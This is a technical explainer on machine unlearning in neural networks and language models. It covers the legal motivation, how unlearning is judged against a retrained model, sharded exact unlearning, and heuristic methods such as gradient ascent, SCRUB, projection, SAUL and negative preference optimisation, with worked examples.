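# Machine unlearning without a deletion guarantee: methods that maximise retain-set performance minus forget-set performance

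## Removing data from a trained model: the task and the standard of success

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Cauwenberghs and Poggio studied the problem more than twenty years ago for support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier, under the name "decremental learning". The present interest comes largely from law. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) recounts that from around 2016 technical experts and policymakers began to invoke unlearning as a way to honour the right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. A company that receives an erasure request can easily delete the person's row from its database, but this does not change a model already trained on that row.

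The forget set contains the training examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains all the other training examples. The original model is the one the developer trained on both sets, before any unlearning.

### How training leaves traces

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training begins with random values for them. The training program then takes an example, runs the model on it and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the right answer. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The program moves every parameter a small step against its slope, so that the loss on this example falls:

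new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss

It then repeats the step on the next example, and so on, millions of times or more. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word).

A model with one parameter can show why subtracting a record's training step may not remove the record's influence. Suppose the model predicts the same number for everybody, and each training step moves that number halfway towards the value in the current record. Starting from 0, the records 4, 8 and 6 move the parameter to 2, then 5, then 5.5. Without the first record, the parameter would have moved to 4, then 5. Subtracting the first record's step, which was 2, from the final value gives 3.5, which is further from 5 than the original 5.5. The subtraction fails because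 the first record also affected the starting point of each later step.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives this dependence as one of the main reasons unlearning is hard in real networks. Every update reflects all the updates before it. Training programs also draw examples in random order. Researchers have only a limited understanding of how any one example affects the parameters of a deep network, and no separate part of the model holds the record for an engineer to delete.

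Sometimes, though, a model retains the text itself. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 language models whose parameters anyone can download on 200 books. They moved a window along each book, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability reached 0.1 per cent. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, since a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90 per cent would reproduce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. When the researchers prompted it with the opening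 words of the Harry Potter novel, it produced a near-perfect copy of the book. Deleting the book from the training corpus would not remove the copy in the model's parameters.

Most traces are fainter and are usually detected with membership inference, a test that predicts from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. In the strong form of the test, the tester first trains several reference models, some with the example and some without it. Suppose the models trained with a sentence give it a loss of about 2.0, and those trained without it give it a loss of about 2.6. If the model being tested gives the sentence a loss of 2.1, the sentence was probably in its training data, but a loss of 2.3 would be inconclusive.

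It was long unclear how well membership inference works on language models, because training the reference models takes so much compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 of them, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training example above a random example from outside the training data; guessing gives 0.5. For models trained for one pass over the amount of data that standard scaling rules recommend, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Training a small model for two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. The test therefore detects real traces of training data but misses many training examples, so failing to detect membership is weak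 evidence that an example has left no influence.

### The retrained model as reference

Because traces are so hard to find one by one, researchers usually judge unlearning by comparing the result with the retrained model, meaning a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The forget set played no part in that training, so it cannot have influenced the retrained model's parameters.

The comparison needs some care, since two training runs on the same data end with different parameters. What has to match is therefore the whole spread of models that the procedure could produce. Write D for the full training data and F for the forget set. An unlearning procedure is exact if, for every D and every F,

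Unlearn(Train(D), F) has the same probability distribution as Train(D without F).

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give both this definition and a looser one, which only requires the two distributions to be within some fixed distance of each other. They allow this distance to be measured in the parameters or in the model's behaviour, but the baseline is always retraining without F.

Deletion can therefore succeed in this sense even if the retrained model still produces information that was in the forget set, as long as the remaining data supports it. If the forget set holds one newspaper's report of an election and the retain set holds ten others, the retrained model will still name the winner. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and the new model might still produce pictures that resemble him,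 because generative models generalise beyond their training examples.

Retraining meets the standard by construction and may be sensible for a small model, but it is very expensive for the largest ones. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. The estimate rests largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier training at around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations on hundreds of thousands of chips, and reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year.

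Retraining a model costs too much to do for one person's request. Developers could instead collect requests and satisfy them all when they next train a model, which Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, recommends policymakers consider. That spreads the cost, though the people who asked have to wait. Liu also points out that finding the data is expensive. To leave out Harry Potter, for example, developers would have to locate every reference to it in a trillion tokens.

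### Exact unlearning with shards

A developer who plans ahead can keep the guarantee of retraining with less computation. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known scheme, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the training data into shards and trains one model on each, with no exchange of information between models. For each query, the system combines the models' predictions, in the simplest case by majority vote. When an erasure request arrives, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contains the record, which with 20 shards means retraining on about a twentieth of the data.

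Dividing each shard into slices saves further time. The training program adds one slice at a time and saves the parameters before each addition. Retraining can then resume from the last state saved before the deleted record was added, though the saved states require some extra storage.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to check the finished model for traces of the deleted record. Liu writes that "the algorithm is the proof", since the other models were never trained on the record and the affected one was retrained without it.

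In the original experiments, Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each, and the speed-up varied by dataset. On Purchase, a set of shopping records, the scheme handled 8 requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining. On SVHN, a set of images of house numbers, it handled 18 requests 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images with the right label among the model's five best guesses dropped by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that drop to about two points, but the guarantee then does not cover the data used to train the starting model. Bourtoule and colleagues also found that the gains from sharding disappear once the number of requests reaches about three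 times the number of shards.

The scheme suits large language models poorly because each constituent model learns from only a fraction of the data, whereas these systems have improved through training single large models on as much text as possible. Liu wonders whether newer techniques for merging models might make shards practical again. A developer would still have to adopt sharding before training begins, so it cannot help with a model that already exists.

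### Erasing records and suppressing knowledge

Much of the work on language models uses the word "unlearning" to mean stopping a model from displaying some piece of knowledge or some ability, rather than removing particular records. WMDP, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cyber security, and a method does well if the model answers fewer of them correctly afterwards. Such a test doesn't define a set of training records to remove, so there is no model retrained without them to compare with.

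A method can achieve one of the two aims without achieving the other. A retrained model satisfies the person who wanted their record erased, yet it may still produce the output that a safety team wanted to prevent. A filter that blocks certain answers may satisfy the safety team while leaving every parameter unchanged. Yoon and colleagues give a case in which the difference would matter. A developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to unlearn them. If the model then fails on the exact questions in that dataset, it will pass a simple test of unlearning, but it may keep a general mathematical skill that it acquired from the solutions. Whether unlearning should remove that skill depends on whether a model trained without the solutions would have had it too.

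Requests to suppress knowledge also have no natural boundary. "Forget Stephen King" could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. A ban on help with bomb-making might cover only step-by-step instructions or extend to ordinary chemistry. Someone has to set the boundary as a matter of policy, because no dataset specifies it.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified forget set, and should call the rest suppression, editing, refusal or whatever else fits. Usage has probably spread too far for that. Their underlying point does not depend on the vocabulary, however. A lower score on hazardous questions is good evidence that a model has become less useful to someone asking those questions in that form, and it is almost no evidence that the influence of any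 training record has gone. The difference also affects how much proof is necessary. Liu observes that someone who withdraws permission to use their data may need a proof of removal, while a developer correcting a model's faults can often make do with a method that seems to work. (How far the right to erasure applies to trained models at all is still in dispute.)

### Four families of methods

Methods differ most in what they can guarantee about how close the unlearned model is to a retrained one. The strongest guarantee short of exact unlearning is a deletion certificate, a proof that nobody could reliably tell the results of unlearning from those of retraining, for any dataset and forget set the proof covers. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use such guarantees to sort the literature into four families.

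| Family | What it promises | Usual technique | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same distribution as retraining | Retraining, in full or by shards | 9 |
| Non-certifiable | No proven bound on the distance from retraining | Further training on the retain set, or steps that raise the loss on the forget set | 98 |
| Convex-certifiable | A certificate for models with a convex loss | A correction calculated from the slope and curvature of the loss | 14 |
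| Non-convex-certifiable | A certificate for some deep networks, under stated conditions | Further training with added random noise | 11 |

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so any local minimum is the lowest point overall. This makes it possible to estimate where the minimum would move if some of the data were absent. The loss of a deep neural network is not convex, so the proofs for the convex case do not carry over. The proofs in the last family do apply to deep networks, but many of them assume smoothness or curvature conditions that modern networks may violate.

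Non-certifiable methods account for 98 of the 132 papers, or about three quarters. Zhang and colleagues selected the papers by hand and concentrated on methods that scale to large models, so the proportion describes research on large models better than the whole field. Among the 98, they count 55 papers on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), 17 on gradient ascent (which reverses the ordinary training step so that the loss on the forget set rises), 1 on influence functions (which estimate the effect of single examples) and 25 on other techniques. Fine-tuning and gradient ascent are appealing because they need little more than the tools of ordinary training, and a developer can apply them to an existing model. Researchers also call non-certifiable methods heuristic. In most of them, the developer chooses a measure of performance, such as accuracy, and adjusts the model until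 the measure is low on the forget set and still high on the retain set.

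## The shared objective: retain-set performance minus forget-set performance

Zhang and colleagues write the aim of most non-certifiable methods as a single formula:

maximise over Unlearn: M(u; retain set) − M(u; forget set), where u = Unlearn(Train(D), D, F)

As before, D is the full training data, F is the forget set and Train(D) is the original model. Unlearn is the procedure that turns the original model into the unlearned model u. It may use all of D as well as F, because most methods need some retain-set examples. M takes a model and a set of examples and returns a number that is higher when the model performs better on them. Strictly, the formula describes a search over procedures, but in practice a developer picks one procedure and looks for the parameters and training settings that make the difference large. Zhang and colleagues call such methods "metric-driven".

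Suppose M is accuracy, and the original model labels 99 per cent of the retain set and 98 per cent of the forget set correctly. Its score is 0.01, and the highest possible score is 1. A procedure that reduces the two accuracies to 96 per cent and 10 per cent raises the score to 0.86.

### Choosing the measure

For a classifier, M is usually accuracy. Accuracy also works for a language model that answers multiple-choice questions, as in WMDP. Each WMDP question has four options, so random guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy, and developers generally aim for that on the hazardous questions.

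Free text needs a different measure. A common test case is *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark with 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. A developer trains a model on all 4,000 pairs, which are its only source of information about the authors, and then has to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. One measure is the probability that the model gives to the true answer. Another is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and the true answer share in the same order. The version common here divides the length of that sequence by the length of the true answer.

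ROUGE-L is easy to calculate but crude. If the true answer is "She writes books about leadership", the answer "She writes books about gardening" scores 0.8, although it gets the only fact wrong. "Leadership is her subject" gets the fact right and scores 0.2.

Some benchmarks use the same measure on both sets, as in the formula. *MUSE* (2024), which tests the removal of books and news articles, averages the ROUGE scores of a model's answers to questions about the text to give a measure called KnowMem. *EvoMU* (2026) reports KnowMem on the forget set, where lower is better, and on the retain set, where higher is better. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does the same with ROUGE-L on TOFU. Extraction Strength, which measures how easily a model can reconstruct the target text from a limited prompt, is another candidate. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) brought together 16 measures, tested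 how faithfully they track what a model knows, and found Extraction Strength among the most reliable.

Other evaluations follow the formula more loosely. For WMDP, developers compare accuracy on the hazardous questions with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) averages a utility score and a forgetting score. On the task of forgetting 5 per cent of the TOFU authors, one baseline with a utility of 0.00 and a forgetting score of 64.68 averaged 32.34, while another with a utility of 36.34 and a forgetting score of 0.00 averaged 18.17. The average therefore ranks a useless model well above one that forgot nothing, which shows a weakness of adding or subtracting two scores. TOFU's own utility score is a harmonic mean of nine measures, so it falls to zero if any one of them does.

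### From a measure to a loss

Most methods train on a loss and report accuracy or ROUGE afterwards, because accuracy has no useful gradient to train on. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.90, and unlearning lowers this to 0.45 while the next most likely token has 0.40. The model still picks the right token, so its accuracy is unchanged, but the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability, rises from 0.11 to 0.80. If the probability then falls to 0.39, accuracy on this token drops from 1 to 0.

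A low loss means high performance, so the signs change over. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, write the trainable version as

minimise over θ: R(θ) − ρF(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, R(θ) is the loss on the retain set and F(θ) is the loss on the forget set. (F on its own is still the forget set itself.) The forget weight ρ sets how much raising the forget loss counts against keeping the retain loss low.

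Zhao and colleagues divide both losses by the number of examples in the whole training set, so R + F is the loss the developer minimised in the original training. At ρ = −1 the objective is R + F, and its minimiser is the original model. At ρ = 0 only R is left, and its minimiser is the retrained model. Unlearning methods that use gradient ascent set ρ above zero.

Other papers average over each set separately, which changes what the weight means. TOFU's 1 per cent task has 40 forget examples and 3,960 retain examples. If the two averages have equal weight, one forget example counts as much as 99 retain examples. Under the convention of Zhao and colleagues with ρ = 1, it counts as much as one retain example. A weight copied from one paper to another can therefore be wrong by a factor of 99 on this task.

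### The common methods as cases

The table below shows how the main methods fit the objective. It includes SCRUB, an algorithm from *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* by Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023).

| Method | What it does | What protects the retained data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent alone | Raises F(θ) and leaves out R(θ) | Nothing except stopping early |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | Lowers R(θ) with ρ = 0, starting from the original model | The retain loss |
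| Gradient difference | Lowers R(θ) − ρF(θ) | The retain loss |
| KL minimisation | Raises F(θ) and penalises changed outputs on the retain set | Closeness to the original model |
| SCRUB | Alternates between forgetting and repair | The retain loss and closeness to the original model |
| Projection | Removes the harmful part of each forgetting step | The direction of the step |
| Constrained unlearning | Lowers R(θ) while requiring F(θ) to reach a threshold | The retain loss, and a limit on how much forgetting the method pursues |
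| Direct weight editing | Changes selected weights without gradient training | The choice of weights and of the change |

Gradient ascent alone shows why the other methods also try to preserve retain-set performance. In the MUSE News experiments of *GROM* (2026), it lowered KnowMem on the forget set further than the paper's own method did, but it also reduced KnowMem on the retain set to 0.00.

Fine-tuning on the retain set has the opposite difficulty, since a short run may hardly change the model. With ρ = 0 the objective is the same as in retraining, but fine-tuning starts from the original model, which already has a low loss on the retain set, so the gradients are small. Kurmanji and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning performed poorly in all their bias-removal tests.

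Direct weight editing fits the general formula even when it does not lower R(θ) − ρF(θ) step by step, because the formula does not specify how the procedure works. *GROM*, for example, changes selected layers in one operation without using gradients. On MUSE Books it cut word-for-word reproduction of the forget set from 99.56 to 2.40 while keeping KnowMem on the retain set at 65.56, the highest among the unlearning methods in the comparison.

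### Protecting the retained data with a loss

The simplest way to protect retain-set performance is to use the ordinary retain loss. In gradient difference, each step raises the loss on a few forget examples and lowers it on a few retain examples. How well this works depends on which retain examples the program draws. In *TOFU*'s experiments, each epoch went through the forget set once and used no more retain examples than there were forget examples. Over the five epochs of the 1 per cent task, that allows at most 200 draws from 3,960 retain examples. The other retain examples benefit only if they resemble those drawn.

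A second kind of protection penalises the model for departing from the original model's outputs. At each position in a retained text, both models give a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two lists of probabilities are:

KL = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

where p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the new model's. Suppose there are only three tokens and the original model gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the new model gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.03. If it gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the divergence is about 1.17. KL minimisation adds the average of this quantity over the retain examples to the negative of the forget loss.

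The penalty preserves more of the model's behaviour than the ordinary loss does because it also covers the probabilities of the wrong tokens. But its reference is the original model, which learned from the forget set. For linear regression, Zhao and colleagues derive how much retraining changes the outputs on any given data, and the outputs generally change even on retained examples that overlap with the forget set. A method that keeps those outputs unchanged therefore preserves part of the influence it should remove.

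The choice of retain term can decide whether a method works. *Attention Smoothing* tested two retain terms, a KL penalty and an alternative, with a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know". When the model had to forget 1 per cent of the TOFU authors, utility was 73.67 with the KL penalty and 77.68 with the alternative. At 5 per cent, utility was 0.00 with the KL penalty and 72.74 with the alternative.

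### SCRUB: alternating between forgetting and repair

SCRUB treats the original model as a teacher and the model under revision as a student, which starts as an exact copy. Kurmanji and colleagues first tried to move the student's outputs away from the teacher's on the forget set alone. Performance fell there, as they wanted, but it fell on the retain set as well. They arrived at this objective:

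minimise: a × (average KL on the retain set) + b × (average loss on the retain set) − (average KL on the forget set)

Each KL term compares the student's outputs with the teacher's, and the developer sets the weights a and b. The student has to stay close to the teacher on retained examples, predict their labels correctly, and move away from the teacher on forget examples.

When Kurmanji and colleagues minimised all three terms together, the loss oscillated, because the steps interfered with one another. SCRUB therefore takes them in turn. It goes through the forget set once, moving the student away from the teacher, and then through the retain set once to repair the damage. After several such rounds it makes some further passes over the retain set alone. Training stops when the error on the forget set has risen and the error on the retain set has not. (For privacy requests, where an unusually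 high error can itself give an example away, an extended version goes back to an earlier saved state.)

SCRUB's alternation between forgetting steps and retain steps still needs careful tuning. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) ran SCRUB for 1,000 steps and used forgetting steps only in the first 200, following the original advice to confine them to early training. It also had to lower the learning rate because the original value made training unstable. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applies the same alternation to language models.

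### Projecting out the harmful part of a step

Projection methods change the direction of the forgetting step. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the slopes of the forget loss are (4, −2) and those of the retain loss are (1, 1). A small forgetting step of η(4, −2) raises the forget loss by about (4 × 4 + 2 × 2)η = 20η, but it also raises the retain loss by about (4 × 1 − 2 × 1)η = 2η. The method subtracts the part of the direction that lies along the retain slopes, which here is (1, 1), leaving (3, −3). A step of η(3, −3) changes the retain loss by about (3 − 3)η = 0 and still raises the forget loss by about 18η.

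In general, if s is the forgetting step and r is the list of retain slopes, the projected step is

s − (s·r / r·r) r

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. *PURGE* (2026) applies this correction only when the two aims conflict, so it leaves a step alone if it would lower the retain loss anyway. *UNO* (2025) includes a mirror-image version, which removes the forget direction from a retain step. Such a step improves the model on the retain set and, to a first approximation, leaves the forget loss where it is.

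Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, extend the idea to several retain gradients. They take the gradients of a small batch of retain examples and remove the part of the forgetting step that is a linear combination of them. They prove that, among steps of a given size that leave the retain loss unchanged to first order, the resulting step makes the fastest progress on forgetting. They also adjust the calculation for optimisers such as Adam, which scale each parameter's step differently.

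The retain loss stays unchanged only to first order, because slopes describe the loss only at the current point and become less accurate as the parameters move. Zhou and colleagues show that the remaining change in the retain loss can grow with the square of the step size, and these changes can add up over the many steps in a run. Their method also needs a representative retain set, since the small batch has to stand for everything the developer wants to keep.

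Their experiments show large gains, but not in every case. They added projection to SimNPO, a gentler alternative to plain ascent, and used it to remove 5 per cent of the TOFU authors from a model with 3 billion parameters. Extraction Strength rose from 0.61 to 0.80 on the retain set and fell from 0.25 to 0.11 on the forget set, so the difference nearly doubled, from 0.36 to 0.69. On MUSE Books, however, a model trained with gradient difference scored 0.0 on questions about retained material, with or without projection.

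Zhou and colleagues combined projection with WGA, another variant of ascent, in the WMDP cyber security test. WGA alone cut accuracy on the hazardous questions from 44.5 to 24.6 per cent, but it also cut MMLU accuracy from 58.5 to 25.5 per cent, which is about chance level. Adding projection preserved most of the model's general knowledge, with MMLU accuracy at 55.0 per cent, but most of the forgetting was lost because accuracy on the hazardous questions fell only to 38.2 per cent.

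### Weights and constraints

Most methods need a weight between the two aims, whatever form the retain side takes, and no single value suits every task. On the same TOFU task, *SOUL* (2024) used a weight of 0.3 for gradient difference with an ordinary optimiser and 2 with an optimiser that also uses the curvature of the loss. Zhao and colleagues derived a rule for choosing ρ from the geometry of the forget set. For linear regression, R(θ) − ρF(θ) has no minimum once ρ is too large, and the rule keeps ρ below that limit. They applied the rule to random sets of 200 images drawn from the same collection of handwritten digits, and the resulting values of ρ differed by a factor of about ten.

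An alternative is to state how much forgetting is enough. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, pose the task as

minimise R(θ) subject to F(θ) ≥ α

Here F(θ) is the average loss on the forget set and α is a threshold that the developer chooses. The program enforces the threshold with a multiplier λ, which does the work of ρ but changes during training:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + μ(α − F(θ))

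The number μ sets how fast λ changes. The TOFU experiments use α = 10 and μ = 0.001. With these values, λ grows by 0.008 at every step while the forget loss is 2, and the forgetting steps become stronger. If the forget loss reaches 12, λ shrinks by 0.002 at every step. While λ is zero, the program makes no forgetting steps and only lowers the retain loss. If the forget loss later drops below 10, λ rises again.

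Choi and colleagues contrast this with earlier constrained methods such as Primal-Dual Unlearning, which keep increasing forgetting while limiting the damage to retain-set performance. To guard against small changes to the weights, SAUL also requires the forget loss to be high even after a slight shift of the weights in the direction that would best recover the forgotten answers. Choi and colleagues say that this safeguard does not by itself imply resistance to hostile prompts or attempts to recover the material.

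In the 1 per cent TOFU task, a language model judged whether answers were correct. The original model answered 81.4 per cent of questions about real authors correctly. SAUL scored 41.4 per cent without the constraint mechanism and 71.4 per cent with it, at a similar level of forgetting. The constraint therefore prevented much of the damage to related knowledge, but accuracy on the retained fictitious authors still fell from 90.0 to 68.3 per cent. In the 10 per cent task, an existing method with the same constraint mechanism had a higher overall utility than the full SAUL method, at 82.0 against 76.9.

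A threshold is easier to interpret than a weight, but the developer still has to find a good one. Choi and colleagues used α = 10 for TOFU, 40 for MUSE News, 55 for MUSE Books and 0.0015 for WMDP, because the forget losses were on different scales. They list the choice of threshold as an open problem. The TOFU value is also very high. If the loss is an average over tokens, as is usual for language models, a loss of 10 means the tokens of the true answer have a typical probability of about 1 in 22,000. Most of those tokens belong to ordinary English words, and a model that had never seen the answer would assign them much higher probabilities.

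### SAUL's prediction-level certificate

Choi and colleagues also describe a version in which α is the minimum share of forget examples on which the model must fail to reproduce the true answer exactly. With α = 0.95, the model must fail on at least 95 per cent of the examples. They call the quantity that guarantees this a "prediction-level certificate".

The calculation starts from a margin for each token of the true answer. The margin is the probability the model assigns to the true token, given the question and the preceding true tokens, minus the highest probability it assigns to any other token. If the margin is zero or negative, the true token is not the model's single most likely choice, and one such token is enough for the answer to fail exact match.

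A count of failures changes in jumps, just as accuracy does, so Choi and colleagues replace it with a smooth score:

score = 1 − log(1 + exp(margin / τ + 1))

where τ sets how sharply the score falls near a margin of zero. With τ = 0.1, a margin of −0.5 gives 0.98 and a margin of 0.2 gives −2.05. The score never exceeds 1, and it is always below 0 when the margin is positive. For each answer they take the highest score among its tokens, and then they average over the forget set. Because no answer's score can exceed its true failure value, which is 1 or 0, the average cannot exceed the true share of failures. If the average is at least 0.95, at least 95 per cent of the answers fail.

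The bound is correct but conservative. If 98 of 100 answers have a highest score of 0.98 and the other two have −2.05, the certificate guarantees a failure rate of only about 92 per cent when the real rate is 98. Anyone who can calculate the margins can also count the failures to get the exact rate. The smooth score would be more useful as a training target, but the main implementation trains on the ordinary forget loss and checks the certificate afterwards.

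Failing exact match is also a weak form of forgetting. One TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City, and the true answer begins "The full name of the fictitious author". A model that begins its answer with "His name is" fails exact match, even if it goes on to give the right name.

The certificate therefore covers only one model's most likely tokens on one list of questions, in one wording. Unlike a deletion certificate, it involves no comparison with a retrained model, and a model can satisfy it while the forget set still affects its answers to every other question. Choi and colleagues warn against reading SAUL as a complete guarantee of removal.

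### What the formula does not contain

The general formula does not include the retrained model, so an unlearned model can get nearly the same score as the retrained one while behaving very differently. On MUSE Books, Choi and colleagues report that the retrained model has a KnowMem of 74.5 on the retain set and 28.9 on the forget set, a difference of 45.6. SAUL has 48.3 and 0.8, a difference of 47.5. The retrained model answers far more of the retained questions and still gets a fair amount right about the forgotten books.

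Researchers know about this gap and often report other measures that compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test on the two models' outputs. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats a value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting, although a high p-value only means that the test did not detect a difference. MUSE's PrivLeak compares how well a membership inference test works on the two models. Both measures require a retrained model. Benchmark designers can train one because their tasks are small, but a developer who already had one would not need to unlearn.

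M also scores a single model, whereas exact unlearning is defined over the probability distribution of models a procedure might produce. A procedure that removes a record completely in 99 runs out of 100 and does nothing in the other run would have an almost perfect average score. But an observer who saw the model from the failed run could still tell that the record had been in the training data.

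A developer calculates the score for one training set and one forget set, often after choosing the settings that do best on them, so a high score does not guarantee similar performance on other datasets. For each SCRUB result it reported, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tried eight values of one trade-off weight, from 0.001 to 10, and kept the best outcome. These results show what SCRUB can achieve with a well-chosen weight, but they do not establish which weight the next deletion request will need.

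## How the forget term lowers performance

Methods that maximise R(θ) − ρF(θ) differ mainly in how they raise the forget loss and how far they raise it, with the simplest method setting no limit.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent takes the ordinary training step and reverses its sign:

new θ = θ + η × gradient of the average of −log π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) over the forget set

Here η is the learning rate, and π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to the answer y after the question x. Reversing the sign does not retrace the original training, for the same reason that subtracting a step failed in the one-parameter model above. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys gradient-based methods and concludes that ascent moves the parameters along a new path and leaves the model's internal representations largely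 intact.

The loss −log p has no upper limit, so more ascent always improves the objective. The loss is 4.6 when p is one in a hundred, 13.8 when p is one in a million and 27.6 when p is one in a trillion.

The ascent steps also grow as the model forgets, then stay near full size for as long as the program runs. A language model computes a score for every possible token, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If p is the true token's probability, the slope of −log p with respect to that token's score is −(1 − p). If the program could adjust the scores directly, an ascent step would lower the true token's score by η(1 − p), which is 0.01η when p is 0.99, 0.5η when p is 0.5 and 0.999η when p is 0.001. In ordinary training, the same factor shrinks the steps to almost nothing as p approaches 1.

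The damage spreads because the model uses the same parameters for everything, and most of the tokens in a forget answer are ordinary words that it needs elsewhere. *Negative Preference Optimization* calls the result "catastrophic collapse". When the researchers used ascent to remove 5 per cent of the TOFU authors, the model's utility soon fell to zero and it produced gibberish. In the 1 per cent task, the model most resembled the retrained model at the sixth step, after which the resemblance dropped sharply, even with a retain loss. A developer can stop early, but the best stopping point varied between tasks without a clear pattern.

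Gradient ascent pushes the probability of every forget answer towards zero. No model reaches zero, and a model retrained without the forget data stays well above it. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Simplicity Prevails* that a model retrained without 5 per cent of the TOFU authors still gave the true answers about them a length-adjusted probability of 0.15, compared with 0.99 in the original model. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a single token with a probability near zero is enough to make the loss very large, whatever the probabilities of the other tokens.

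### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps the direction of gradient ascent but makes the steps fade. It comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training a model on pairs of answers of which people prefer one. Write r for the log-ratio log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>), which compares an answer's probability under the current model with its probability under a reference model. The DPO loss for one pair is

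−(1/β) log σ(β r<sub>preferred</sub> − β r<sub>rejected</sub>)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>) and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. In unlearning, the forget answer is a rejected answer with no preferred partner. NPO therefore drops the preferred term, uses the original model as the reference and doubles the scale:

NPO loss = −(2/β) × average over the forget set of log σ(−β log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>))

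Since log σ(−t) equals −log(1 + e<sup>t</sup>), the loss for one example is (2/β) log(1 + e<sup>βr</sup>). Its slope with respect to r is 2e<sup>βr</sup>/(1 + e<sup>βr</sup>). The reference model does not change during unlearning, so the gradient of r is simply the gradient of log π<sub>θ</sub>, which is what gradient ascent uses. Replacing e<sup>βr</sup> with π<sub>θ</sub><sup>β</sup>/π<sub>ref</sub><sup>β</sup> gives

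NPO gradient = [2π<sub>θ</sub><sup>β</sup> / (π<sub>θ</sub><sup>β</sup> + π<sub>ref</sub><sup>β</sup>)] × gradient ascent's gradient

The factor in brackets is a weight for each forget example. The table below gives the weight for β = 0.1 and what each log-ratio would mean for a typical token in a 50-token answer.

| Log-ratio r | Loss | Weight | Probability of a typical token, relative to the original model |
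|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 1 | 100 per cent |
| −10 | 6.3 | 0.54 | 82 per cent |
| −50 | 0.13 | 0.013 | 37 per cent |

NPO initially takes the same step as gradient ascent. When the log-ratio reaches −50, the step is about 75 times smaller, although a typical token has lost less than two thirds of its probability. If the weight alone determined the speed, each further fall of 10 in the log-ratio would take about 2.7 times as many steps as the previous one.

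*Negative Preference Optimization* analyses logistic regression, a simple classifier, when the forget examples are few and overlap little. It proves that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. As β approaches zero, NPO's weight on every forget example approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

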